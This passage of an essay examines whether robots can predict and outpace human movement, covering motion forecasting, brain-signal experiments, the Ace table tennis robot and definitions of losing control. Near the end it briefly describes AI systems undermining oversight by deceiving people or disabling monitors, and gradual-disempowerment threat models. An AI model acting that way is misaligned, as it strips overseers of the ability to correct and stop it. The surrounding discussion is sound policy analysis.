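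Even the early improvement is smaller than it looks, because many of the older models predict only how the body moves relative to the hips, and Bermuth and colleagues had to adapt them to predict movement across a room. On their original task, the error fell from 112 millimetres for a 2020 model to 105 for the best 2024 one, or about 6 percent in four years. The speech-recognition network behind MotionConformer also dates from 2020, and it scored 147 with only minor changes. Researchers could apparently have had nearly all of today's accuracy five years earlier if they had borrowed from speech recognition.

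Larger models have not helped either. When Bermuth and colleagues enlarged MotionConformer from 9 million to 122 million parameters, its error rose from 143 to 145 millimetres. More recordings help where they are scarce. They had only about 13 minutes of training data for two people interacting closely, and adding the Human3.6M recordings cut the error from 207 to 191 millimetres.

In 2026, Tang and colleagues applied their staged training method to a 2022 model that predicts body pose. On the Human3.6M dataset, the model's error one second ahead fell from 110.3 to about 109 millimetres. The improvement was proportionally larger at 80 milliseconds, where the error fell from 10.3 to 9.1 millimetres.

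Forecasts of where people will walk have improved much more than forecasts of body pose. In recordings from a kitchen that was not in the training data, Ozsoy and colleagues' model predicted a person's path two seconds ahead with an error of 267 millimetres, compared with 388 for the previous best model. The error in body pose fell only from 127 to 122 millimetres, and at half a second the path was no more accurate than before. Forecasts of position also have more room to improve. For one version of their model, Yang and colleagues found an error of 127 millimetres at one second when they scored body pose alone, and 194 when they included the person's place in the room.

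Step 1 therefore looks doubtful if "ever better" means rapid gains in predicting an arm's reach a fraction of a second ahead. It is more plausible if it means predicting how someone will cross a room over the next couple of seconds.

There is little evidence on whether movement can be predicted ever further ahead, because researchers stop measuring accuracy for longer forecasts. Ozsoy and colleagues also produced ten-second forecasts, but scored them on how realistic and varied the movements were. A forecast can score well on realism even if it shows the person walking to the wrong cupboard.

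### Fitting the past and forecasting the future

A model can account for everything a person has just done and still be wrong about what comes next. Oyama, Sawada and Tani showed this with a humanoid robot in *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing* (2026). One of the researchers moved the robot's arms by hand while a network tracked four joint angles. The network could rely mainly on learned patterns or on incoming measurements, and it tended to switch to the measurements when it was reproducing the recent movement poorly.

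When the operator repeated a movement that the network had learned, switching the network to rely on the measurements reduced the error in reproducing the recent movement by 67 percent and the error in predicting the next step by 65 percent. When the operator moved freely, the reductions were 61 and 20 percent. The network still fitted the past well, but this improved its predictions much less. The size of the contrast is uncertain because the experiment had only one operator and four trained networks, and Oyama and colleagues used different settings for the free movements.

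A standard result in statistics explains why more training can't always close this gap. For any program that forecasts a position from what it has observed:

average squared error = average squared distance between the forecast and the mean of the possible futures + average variance of the possible futures

The first term is the program's own error, which training on enough recordings can shrink towards zero. The variance measures how much people differ in what they do next after the program has observed exactly the same thing. In the two-cup example, the midpoint's average squared error of 900 is all variance, so a million more recordings of people choosing evenly between the cups would not lower it.

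The variance depends on what the robot observes, so other kinds of data could reduce it. A robot that tracked the person's eyes, or knew that one cup held coffee and the person only drank tea, would no longer have to treat both cups as equally likely. Ozsoy and colleagues gave their model the positions of nearby objects and other people, which reduced the path error at two seconds from 290 to 267 millimetres. Most of their advantage over the previous best model came from other parts of their method, but recordings of the person alone could not have provided this modest gain.

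A person can also mislead the robot deliberately, for example by moving their hand 20 centimetres towards cup A while intending to take cup B. The goal-inference formula would favour cup A, as it would for a real reach. Recordings of feints would help the robot recognise one if feints differ slightly from real reaches, but not if the person copies the start of a real reach exactly. If someone hasn't decided which cup to take, there is no settled intention for the robot to discover.

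### A duel with a computer

Brain signals can reveal that a person is preparing to move before the movement starts. One such signal, the *readiness potential*, is a slow change in electrical activity over the brain's movement areas. It can begin more than a second before a voluntary movement, and electrodes on the scalp can record it.

In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people could still cancel a movement after a computer had predicted it from this signal. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment as a duel. Ten people each sat facing a screen, with a button on the floor. They chose when to press the button with a foot, and won a point if they pressed it while a light on the screen was green. They lost a point if they pressed it after the light had turned red.

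In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. The researchers used the brain recordings from this stage to train a program to recognise an upcoming movement. In the two later stages, the program turned the light red whenever it predicted that the person was about to press. An electrode on the calf recorded when the muscles became active.

People won about two-thirds of the trials in the first stage but only about a third once the program was predicting their movements. In roughly 20 percent of the later trials, they pressed despite the red light and lost a point. In about 15 percent, they started to move but stopped before pressing. In the rest, the light turned red and they showed no sign of moving.

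Those last trials are ambiguous, because the program may have detected a real intention or raised a false alarm. To find out, the researchers had the program record some of its predictions without changing the light. Many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the muscles became active. When the light did turn red that early, people hardly ever moved, so they had probably been preparing to press and had cancelled in time. A separate brain signal of preparation also appeared in these trials but not after the random red lights of the first stage, which supports this explanation.

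When the light turned red less than about 200 milliseconds before the movement, people could not avoid starting to move, although they could sometimes stop before pressing the button. Blankertz and colleagues call this limit the *point of no return* and note that it probably varies between trials. *Probing for Intentions* (2019) gives an estimate of 130 milliseconds from a different method, in which a signal interrupts people who are about to act. Both figures probably depend on how long people take to notice a signal and respond, as well as on when the decision becomes final.

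In a later experiment, Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues (2021), in *Suppress Me if You Can*, found that people can't suppress the readiness potential even when they try. They can still call off the movement, so a program that reads this signal can correctly detect that a person is preparing to move but wrongly predict that they will. No amount of training data would remove that possibility. The signal also gives limited information about the movement itself. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* (2016) points out, the program predicted whether and when people would move, not what they would do, since there was only one button.

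The same kind of signal could let a car brake before its driver does. In a driving simulator study by Blankertz and colleagues, 18 people followed a car that sometimes braked hard. Using brain and muscle signals, a program could detect an intention to brake about 130 milliseconds earlier than it could from the pedals. At 100 kilometres an hour, this would shorten the stopping distance by 3.66 metres. But a driver who is preparing to brake may realise that swerving is safer, and if the car has already braked, that option is gone. Blankertz and colleagues conclude that these signals should not trigger any critical action, because the time is saved by acting while a person could still reconsider.

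### Predicting choices

Beyond a second or two, a person's movements depend less on momentum and more on what they choose to do. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur, a program that predicts choices, by further training a large language model on the results of 160 psychological experiments (*Centaur*, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). The experiments had 60,092 participants, who made about 10.7 million choices. They range from risk-taking and learning from rewards to moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

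Centaur takes a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. Researchers score it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice, so lower is better. A probability of 0.8 scores −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, while giving two options equal probability always scores about 0.69. For people whose data was not used in training, Centaur predicted choices better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

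Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts behaviour well but dispute what this means. *Centaur: A model without a theory* calls the collection of experiments a valuable resource but objects to treating Centaur as a step towards a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing human behaviour shows that a program works like a human mind.

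In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University tested whether Centaur understands the instructions in its tasks. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and removed the instructions that told participants what to do. In another version, they replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". If Centaur had understood and followed this order, it would have stopped predicting people well. It did worse than with the original instructions, but still outperformed the psychological models on all four tasks. When the researchers removed everything except the list of choices, Centaur outperformed the psychological models on two tasks. They conclude that it relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat their last answer or switch.

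This is a serious objection to Centaur as an account of human thought. But it is much less reassuring to someone who worries about being predicted, because a machine can exploit people's habits without understanding them. People reveal more than they realise if a list of their past choices alone is sometimes enough to outperform psychologists' models.

The evidence is still limited. Centaur's data come mainly from tasks in which people choose among a few options on a screen, and predicting what somebody will do in a kitchen is a very different task. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of people (University of Bristol, *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*). A program can thus be good at predicting which option people choose without being good at predicting how quickly they respond,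 and a robot working beside someone would need to know both.

More data, including records of one person's habits over months, would probably help with much of this, but not with truly random choices. If a person tosses a fair coin to choose between the two cups, no record of their past behaviour can bring the average score below 0.69. People can therefore defend against prediction by randomising, though those who try to be random without a coin may repeat and switch in habitual ways that a program can learn.

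The coin flip makes only the choice of cup unpredictable. Once the person starts reaching, their arm moves like anyone else's, and the robot can infer the goal from the movement.

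## Can robots already outpace people, and do they need to anticipate them?

A fast enough robot doesn't have to guess which cup a person will choose, because it can wait for the hand to move and still reach the cup first. Robots this fast already exist, although so far they mostly play games. The best documented is Ace, a table tennis robot from Sony AI, Sony's research division. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ace works and how it did against strong human players.

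### A table tennis robot with a 20-millisecond delay

Ace is an arm with six rotating joints on a base that slides in two directions. Nine cameras around the court locate the ball 200 times a second, with an average error of 3 millimetres and a delay of 10.2 milliseconds. Spin bends the ball's flight and changes its bounce, so three more devices measure it by following the ball with moving mirrors and a telephoto lens and tracking the logo printed on its surface. They use event cameras, whose pixels respond only to changes in brightness, and produce at least 400 spin estimates a second.

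A neural network called a *policy* turns these measurements into movement. Every 32 milliseconds, it takes in the ball's recent positions and spin, along with the state of the robot's joints. It then outputs a position and speed for each joint to reach 32 milliseconds later. A second program works out a smooth path to those targets and checks that the arm could then return to rest without hitting the table or itself. If the arm couldn't, the robot abandons the stroke and follows the last path that passed the check.

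Dürr and colleagues trained the policy entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its settings to earn more reward. During training, a second network rated the policy's attempts using the ball's exact position and spin, while the policy received only noisy measurements like those from real cameras. The policy thus learned to handle imperfect measurements, and it worked on the real robot without further training.

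Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) gives the robot's total latency as 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. Locating the ball takes 10.2 milliseconds, computing the next movement takes 5, and the motors lag by just under 5. A hard smash leaves the racket at about 20 metres a second. If it kept that speed, the ball would travel 40 centimetres before Ace responded and 4.6 metres before a person did, which is more than the 2.74-metre length of the table.

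During one rally, the ball clipped the net and changed course, but Ace returned it. Dürr and colleagues compared Ace's movement with a simulation of what it would have done if the ball had just cleared the net. The two movements began to differ 49 milliseconds after the ball touched the net. The response probably took longer than 20.2 milliseconds because the policy makes a new decision only every 32 milliseconds. If something unexpected happens just after one decision, the robot can't respond until the next, so its delay ranges from about 20 to 52 milliseconds, which is still less time than a person needs to begin moving.

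In April 2025, Ace played five elite players, who trained about 20 hours a week, and two professionals from the Japanese league. Licensed umpires enforced the official rules, with a few exceptions such as letting the robot serve one-handed. Ace won three of five matches against the elite players and lost both matches against the professionals, winning one of the seven games.

The robot won mainly by being consistent. Its winning shots were no faster on average than its other returns, whereas people won points with their harder shots. It returned more than 75 percent of balls with spin of up to 450 radians a second (about 72 turns a second). Like the human players, it had more trouble with balls faster than 16 metres a second.

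Ace has since improved considerably. According to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), it beat seven of the eight professionals it played between February and April 2026. They included Miu Hirano, once ranked fifth in the world, and Miyuu Kihara, then ranked 26th. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) gives the record as eight out of nine, apparently because it counts one player's two sessions separately. Five of the nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires. In the other four, Ace won all its matches against Hirano and Kihara, half of its matches against one male professional and a third against another. Hirano thought it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because men with more power could break through its defence.

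Nobody lost control of Ace, even though it responds about eleven times faster than its opponents. A light curtain, which detects anything that interrupts its beams, would have triggered an emergency stop if a player had crossed to the robot's side. Because this limit was set in advance, it didn't depend on anyone reaching a button in time. No player set it off during the 2025 matches.

### Ace does not watch its opponent

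Ace reacts to the opponent's shot rather than anticipating it. Its policy receives no information about the opponent's body, and each training attempt begins with the ball already on its way to the robot. In a match, the arm moves to a waiting position after each stroke and follows that plan until the opponent hits the ball.

Sony AI's robot forecasts the ball's flight. In 2026 Sony AI added a reward for moving early to where the ball would arrive, because professionals' shots left the robot less time. Sony AI calls this anticipation, but it differs from anticipating a person, because once someone has hit the ball, its path depends on physics and the player can't change it.

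Ace does use some knowledge about people indirectly. The shots it practised against in simulation came partly from recordings of human players, and later included shots by professionals. Some versions of the policy also use a network trained on past rallies to choose a waiting position from which the arm can easily play its next shot. The network bases this choice on the incoming ball and where Ace intends to send it. This amounts to a rough forecast of the opponent's reply, made without looking at the opponent.

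Ace can beat people without reading their movements, but its speed made Hirano feel as if it anticipated her shots. Wherever she placed the ball, "it felt like it was already waiting there". She also found it hard to tell where Ace would hit the ball, because it gets into position early and stops before it strikes. Sony AI had Ace sample from nine kinds of shot, partly to make it even less predictable.

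Ignoring the opponent has a disadvantage. Dürr and colleagues name modelling human behaviour as a key challenge for robots trained in simulation. To practise winning whole points, Ace would need a simulated opponent that responds as a person would, which the researchers don't have. They therefore rewarded it for good returns rather than for winning points. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, said the version in the paper could still improve its tactics and strategy.

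Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Hitter to Player*, showed how much a robot can gain from knowing just where its opponent stands. They trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to hit the ball to a chosen spot, and then trained a separate network to choose among nine spots. In simulation, the network played opponents that had identical strokes but chose spots by simpler rules. It won 89 percent of points against one that always aimed for the centre, 82 percent against one that chose at random, and 73 percent against one that always aimed as far from the other player as possible.

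The real robot then beat a recreational player 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9 without any information about the player's pose or intentions. A match against one amateur is a weak test, but apparently a robot can win at that level without forecasting body movements.

Other researchers expect this to change as robots face better players. *Whole Body Model Predictive Control for Spin-Aware Quadrupedal Table Tennis* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that can keep up a rally of more than ten hits per player, and predicts that information from an opponent's movements will be important for future table tennis robots.

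### Winning at rock, paper, scissors

A robot hand at the University of Tokyo wins every game of rock, paper, scissors without predicting the person's move. A camera images the person's hand every 2 milliseconds, and a simple program counts the extended fingers to identify the shape. The robot hand then forms the shape that beats it (Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa, 2015, *High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System*).

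A person takes about 60 milliseconds to form the hand shape. The robot starts moving about 30 milliseconds after the person does and finishes within another 30, so the two hands finish almost together. People can't see that the robot started late, and they can't switch to another shape in time because a human response takes about 200 milliseconds.

As Big Think's *Rock, Scissors, Paper, Shoot* points out, the robot recognises what the person is doing instead of predicting what they will do. This avoids several of the limits on prediction. For example, someone who chooses by tossing a coin can't be predicted but will still lose, because the robot responds to the shape of their hand.

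### When a robot gains from watching its opponent

Ace and the robot hand both move fast enough to benefit from their low latency. *LATTE-MV* (Etaat, Kalaria and colleagues, 2025) studied a slower robot and found that watching the opponent made a substantial difference.

They began with about 800 hours of online table tennis videos and extracted 73,222 exchanges of shots by professional players. They reconstructed the players' poses and the ball's path in three dimensions, with average errors of roughly 28 centimetres for the joints and 9 centimetres for the ball. They then trained a network to continue these sequences. The network uses the opponent's movements to forecast where the ball will go before the opponent hits it.

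Such forecasts are often wrong, so the robot needs to know when to trust them. Etaat and colleagues trained five versions of the network on different parts of the data and measured how much their predictions differed. For each of the ball's three coordinates, they calculated a range:

range = average prediction ± q × spread of the five predictions

The researchers chose q using exchanges kept out of training, so that each of the ball's actual coordinates would fall within its range about 85 percent of the time. On new exchanges, all three coordinates fell within their ranges 65 percent of the time. The robot looks for the earliest moment when it could reach any point within the ranges, and moves towards one of those points before the opponent hits the ball.

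They tested this on a simulated arm that slides along a frame at up to 2 metres a second and blocks the ball without swinging. For comparison, another version waited in the middle until the opponent hit the ball, then received the ball's exact future path with no delay. It still returned only 49.9 percent of shots. A third version received the exact path before the opponent hit the ball, which is impossible in practice but shows how much perfect foresight would help.

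| Head start before the hit | Waits for the hit | Forecasts from the opponent's movements | Has perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 49.9% | 57.3% | 62.1% |
| 200 ms | 49.9% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| 400 ms | 49.9% | 58.4% | 65.2% |

With a head start of 200 milliseconds, forecasting raised the return rate by 9.1 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for perfect foresight. A head start of 400 milliseconds was no better than 200, because the robot had more time to move but had to forecast from an earlier part of the opponent's movement, which reveals less about the shot.

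When the robot relied entirely on the forecast, it returned 55.6 percent of shots. It did best when it aimed a tenth of the way back towards the centre, which gave the 59.0 percent in the table. For shots to the far left or right, the range was usually too wide to favour one side. When the range did favour a side, that side was correct more than 85 percent of the time.

These results come only from simulation, and the arm played poorly even with perfect foresight. It may have needed the head start largely because it moved slowly. At 2 metres a second, the frame needs 375 milliseconds to carry the arm 75 centimetres to a wide ball, and the players in the videos hit the ball every 560 milliseconds on average. The simulated robot had no latency, so lower latency would not have helped.

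### When speed can replace prediction

These cases suggest a simple rule. A robot doesn't need to forecast a person's action if:

latency + movement time ≤ time left after the person has committed to the action

The robot hand only just meets this condition, with 30 + 30 milliseconds against about 60. Ace usually meets it, but Etaat and colleagues' simulated arm often doesn't. The result depends on how long the robot takes to finish its own movement, and a fast computer shortens only part of that time.

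The robot handing over tea can't meet the condition if the cup has to arrive at the same moment as the hand, because no time is left once the hand has arrived. But with Ace's latency of 20 milliseconds and an arm that took 50 milliseconds to move, it would have to predict only 70 milliseconds ahead instead of 500. By Bermuth and colleagues' figures, the average prediction error is less than a centimetre at 70 milliseconds and about 7 centimetres at 500.

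The difficulty is moving the cup that fast. To carry something a given distance, starting and stopping at rest, an arm needs an acceleration of at least:

acceleration = 4 × distance / time²

To move the cup 20 centimetres in 400 milliseconds, the arm has to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity. Doing it in 50 milliseconds would take 320 metres per second squared, more than 30 times gravity. Most of the tea would spill, and nobody would want to reach for the cup.

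Heavier machines are even less able to rely on fast reactions instead of prediction. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs almost 14 metres to stop, even if it starts braking immediately. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, braking can prevent a collision only if it began before the person stepped out. Similarly, a robot that fetches a screwdriver while a worker is still finishing the previous step has to predict several seconds ahead, however fast its motors are.

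Discussing the robot hand with the BBC, Sethu Vijayakumar, a robotics professor at Edinburgh University, said that avoiding accidents would require combining "high-speed reaction with high-speed prediction".

Prediction and speed can build on each other, as the argument about losing control assumes, but they are also partly substitutes. The robots that have outpaced people so far have mostly done so without predicting them, and the robots that most need prediction are slow or heavy. The worry that people can't stop a machine in time therefore also applies to some machines that don't predict people.

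### What general-purpose robots can do in late 2026

Ace can't pour tea or even pick up a ball from the floor. Most working robots are specialised too. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports that factories now use more than five million industrial robots, a record.

Humanoids are still rare by comparison. Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the year's total to over 38,000, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth. In China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), executives of Agibot, the leading manufacturer by shipments, call 2026 the first year of real deployment for robots with AI.

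Many of these companies hope to run their machines on general robot models, which are networks trained on many tasks, and often on many kinds of robot, to turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The company Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.7 folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms after learning to fold only with much smaller ones (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Physical Intelligence*, 2026). The model had used the industrial arms for other tasks but had not been trained on any demonstrations of folding with them. In October 2026 the company began letting other businesses adapt its models to their own robots (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

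Success rates have risen but are still far from what a household would need. The robot maker Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that were new to the robots. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that they finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials. On RoboDojo-Sim, a set of simulated tasks, the leading model had an average success rate of about 36 percent at the start of December, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

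These robots are also slow. Physical Intelligence plays one of its demonstration videos at double speed, and its service runs the models on remote computers, which adds network delay. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which compares robot models across many benchmarks, lists slowness among the main remaining problems. Its two highest-ranked systems, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are large language models rather than models designed specifically for robots.

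Size is probably part of the reason. Ace's policy has about 4.5 million adjustable weights, while a robot model that Amazon runs on 500 robots has 62 billion, almost 14,000 times as many. A small network can produce a new movement every 32 milliseconds on modest hardware, which is much harder for a network that also has to recognise a laundry basket and understand instructions. Step 2 of the argument, that robots will act faster than people can, is already true of robots that can do very little else, but more versatile robots are mostly still slower than people.

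### The case for rapid progress

Playground's figures are the best evidence that this could change soon. It measures the share of tasks across five benchmarks that the best model completes at least 80 percent of the time. This share rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and to 43 percent in the next three months.

Playground also compares models by their odds of beating π0, an early Physical Intelligence model. The best model's odds grew 2.4-fold in that year and more than ninefold in the following three months. A ninefold increase would take a model with even odds from winning 50 percent of comparisons to winning 90 percent. On precision tasks, where there had been no measurable progress for a year, the leading model's odds rose 21-fold.

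If this pace continues, Playground projects that within a year the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark, taking minutes and costing about $12 for each. That projects a year ahead from only three months of progress. Even if the projection is right, people will have plenty of time to intervene when a robot takes minutes to do a task. But once companies can make a model succeed, they will have good reason to make it faster and cheaper.

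More data could drive further gains. Figure's robots succeeded in 56 percent of home trials when the company trained the model with its recordings of human behaviour, and in 9 percent when it trained the model without them. The company plans to spend a billion dollars over a year, partly to pay people to film themselves doing chores, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*. The comparison comes from Figure itself, but unfamiliar homes are a much better test than a laboratory the robots already know.

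Another approach is to train *world models*, which predict how a scene will change, including in response to the robot's own actions. They can learn from ordinary video, which is far more plentiful than recordings of robots. Runway's *Praxis-1* adapts a model trained on video to control real robots, and anyone can download its weights. The leading model on RoboDojo-Sim also uses this approach.

World models learn from video, much of which shows people. A model that learns how a scene will change could therefore also learn how the people in it will move, without being trained specifically to forecast poses. Robots might then get better at anticipating people as a side effect of getting better at chores. Researchers would still have to test whether these forecasts are more accurate than those of specialised models, where progress has slowed.

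Humanoid robots have quickly become better at walking as several advances have combined. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin says that humanoids at RoboCup, an international robot football competition, used to fall over so often that people had to follow them around. He credits the improvement to better hardware and controllers that learn in simulation, the same general approach that trained Ace. The 2026 event had 55 humanoid teams. The organisation's trustees play against the robots every year, and Biswas says that beating them used to be trivial but is becoming less easy.

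### The case for slower progress

Sceptics point first to the shortage of physical data. A chatbot can learn from text that people have already written, but someone has to record most robot movements on purpose. At a training centre in southern China, people wearing headsets guide humanoids through tasks such as sorting crates and making coffee. An experienced trainer there gets about one usable movement in 50 attempts, and a novice one in 300, according to the Reuters report *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026). Tang Wenbin, who runs a Chinese robotics company, said that much of what people see is performance presented as work.

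Filming people doing chores is easier, but video leaves out touch. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives the example of separating two pieces of fabric. The robot distorts the cloth if it grips too hard and can't pick it up if it grips too lightly. A video shows where the worker's fingers are but not how hard they press. The problem may still be solvable, since the same report describes robots already at work in Chinese garment factories.

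A robot with a high average success rate can still be unreliable over a series of tasks. If a robot completes each task 80 percent of the time, the threshold in Playground's count, and its failures are independent, it has only about an 11 percent chance of completing ten in a row. At 99 percent, it would still fail at least once in almost one in ten such series. Ace loses a point when it misses a ball, but a robot that serves hot tea needs to drop fewer than one cup in a hundred.

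Better software can probably reduce all these problems, and the gains since September suggest that it is doing so quickly. Inertia is harder to overcome. Mukai and colleagues found that no industrial robot on the market could accelerate and move fast enough to compete with professionals, so they built their own. They redesigned four structural parts, reducing the parts' combined mass from 15.5 to 10.6 kilograms, and chose larger motors for two joints. A larger motor is stronger but also heavier, so the arm needs more force to make the same movement. This limits how much speed engineers can gain by adding power.

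Carrying a battery makes this problem worse for a robot, because the battery adds weight for the motors to move and runs out sooner the harder they work. Ace only slides along a stage at its end of the table, so it doesn't have to carry a power supply around a house. The acceleration formula applies to both kinds of robot. To halve the time of a movement, a humanoid has to accelerate its limbs four times as hard, no matter how good its software is.

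A robot doesn't need to look like a person to be useful. Biswas says that humanoids are rarely the best choice for a task today, because a robot on a stable wheeled base is much easier to control. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol, in the same discussion, prefers different robots designed for different tasks. This is an objection to humanoids more than to fast robots in general. Ace looks nothing like a person, and a machine on rails could outpace someone in a warehouse without legs.

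The most important difference between Ace and a household robot may be their surroundings. Ace's cameras stand on towers around the court, under bright, even light, and track a ball of known size with a logo on it. Dong and colleagues also used external cameras to track the ball and the human player. Of the four humanoid table tennis systems they list, including their own, only SMASH uses cameras on the robot's body. Onboard cameras are therefore possible, but they are harder to use because they move with the robot and furniture or people can block their view.

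A company could install the same kind of cameras in a factory or warehouse, where it controls the lighting and knows what objects to expect. Robots will probably outpace people at useful work there before they do in kitchens. The people who install the cameras there can also decide where the robot may move and how fast.

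## What counts as losing control of a machine?

A warehouse worker who can't react in time to a fast robot may still be able to switch it off a second later. Whether the worker has lost control depends on the definition, and people use "loss of control" for very different events. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares uses of the term. In aviation, it can mean that a remote pilot can't command a drone, and in the car industry, that a car turns away from the path its driver intended. Writers on AI also use it for the extinction of humanity.

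The argument about anticipation must use "losing control" in the same sense throughout. Step 3 is easiest to believe if the phrase means something like the pilot's trouble with the drone, but step 4 is most alarming if it means something close to extinction.

### Whether people can regain control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, uses the term "loss of control" only when two conditions are met. Nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. A delivery robot taken over by hackers doesn't meet the first condition, because the hackers control it. A robot lawnmower that ignores its remote control doesn't meet the second, because somebody can stop it by tipping it over.

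The European Union's code for developers of general-purpose AI has a lower threshold. The European Commission describes the code in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with EU law. Its safety chapter, which concerns only the most advanced models, covers the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording includes temporary losses, so a company that couldn't shut down its model on Monday but managed it on Wednesday would still have lost control for two days. The code treats irreversibility and harm that develops faster than people can respond as factors that make a risk worse, but neither is part of the definition.

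A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, sets the threshold lower still. One of its alternative criteria is that a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, this would include a robot that brings coffee when somebody asks for tea. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will cause false alarms and make real warning signs harder to recognise.

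They propose three degrees, based on how many people an event harms, how badly it harms them, and how hard it is to interrupt. A *deviation* causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They separate a deviation from a bounded loss using the economic threshold at which US agencies treat an event as a national one. A robot that killed one worker would therefore presumably count as a deviation, so a deviation can still be serious.

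The safety report and the EU code both concern general-purpose AI. Ace can only play table tennis, so neither definition of losing control would apply to it, however fast it moved. These definitions could become more relevant to robots if general robot models spread.

### Losing control without a hostile machine

Bengio and colleagues discuss only *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, for example by deceiving people or disabling a monitor. They distinguish this from *passive* loss of control, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that they are no longer in control.

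In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how a passive loss of control could become a catastrophe. They argue that ordinary incentives could gradually erode people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, without hostile AI or a sudden leap in its abilities. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue by taxing wages has a strong reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to work. If robots take over most of the work and the revenue comes from their owners, that reason weakens, even if no robot disobeys anyone.

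*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold. People who are losing their livelihoods might strike or elect a government that halts AI development, and the resulting disorder could slow it down even if nobody planned to.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In the paper's example, a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have stopped production at any time, but went bankrupt because the information came too late. By contrast, drivers can't interrupt an airbag, but it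 does what they want.

Chin and colleagues list four things that control requires:

- People have to be able to set goals and change them.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the parts have to fit the goals of the whole.

Slow reactions limit people's capacity to control a robot, so a fast robot can cause a loss of control under this account too. But equipment that people set up beforehand, such as the light curtain around Ace's side of the table, can provide that capacity.

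### Meaningful human control

The term *meaningful human control* comes from the political and legal debate about autonomous weapons. Veluwenkamp (2022) explains in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that such control is meant to prevent responsibility gaps, situations in which nobody is morally responsible for what a machine does. A person's presence may not be enough. For example, a soldier who approves every target on a screen without time to examine any of them has little influence over the weapon.

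*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. *Tracing* requires that people can always trace the outcome back to at least one human involved in designing or operating the system.

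The designers of the tea robot have a moral reason not to scald anyone, and the relevant fact might be that a sleeve is in the way. The robot meets the tracking condition if it slows down for the sleeve. If it scalds somebody anyway, tracing might lead to the engineer who chose its speed limit or the manager who raised it.

Neither condition requires a person to respond within a quarter of a second. An airbag can meet both, because it inflates in a crash but not over a pothole, and engineers chose the threshold. A slow robot that keeps pouring after the cup is full fails the tracking condition, even though anyone could stop it. This account is the least favourable to step 3 of the argument, because people can keep meaningful control of a machine much faster than they are.

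However, this account is largely about responsibility, and knowing which engineer typed in the wrong speed limit doesn't help the person with the scalded arm. A robot can also respond only to the considerations its designers enabled it to recognise, so when nobody can interrupt a movement, the outcome depends on how well they thought ahead.

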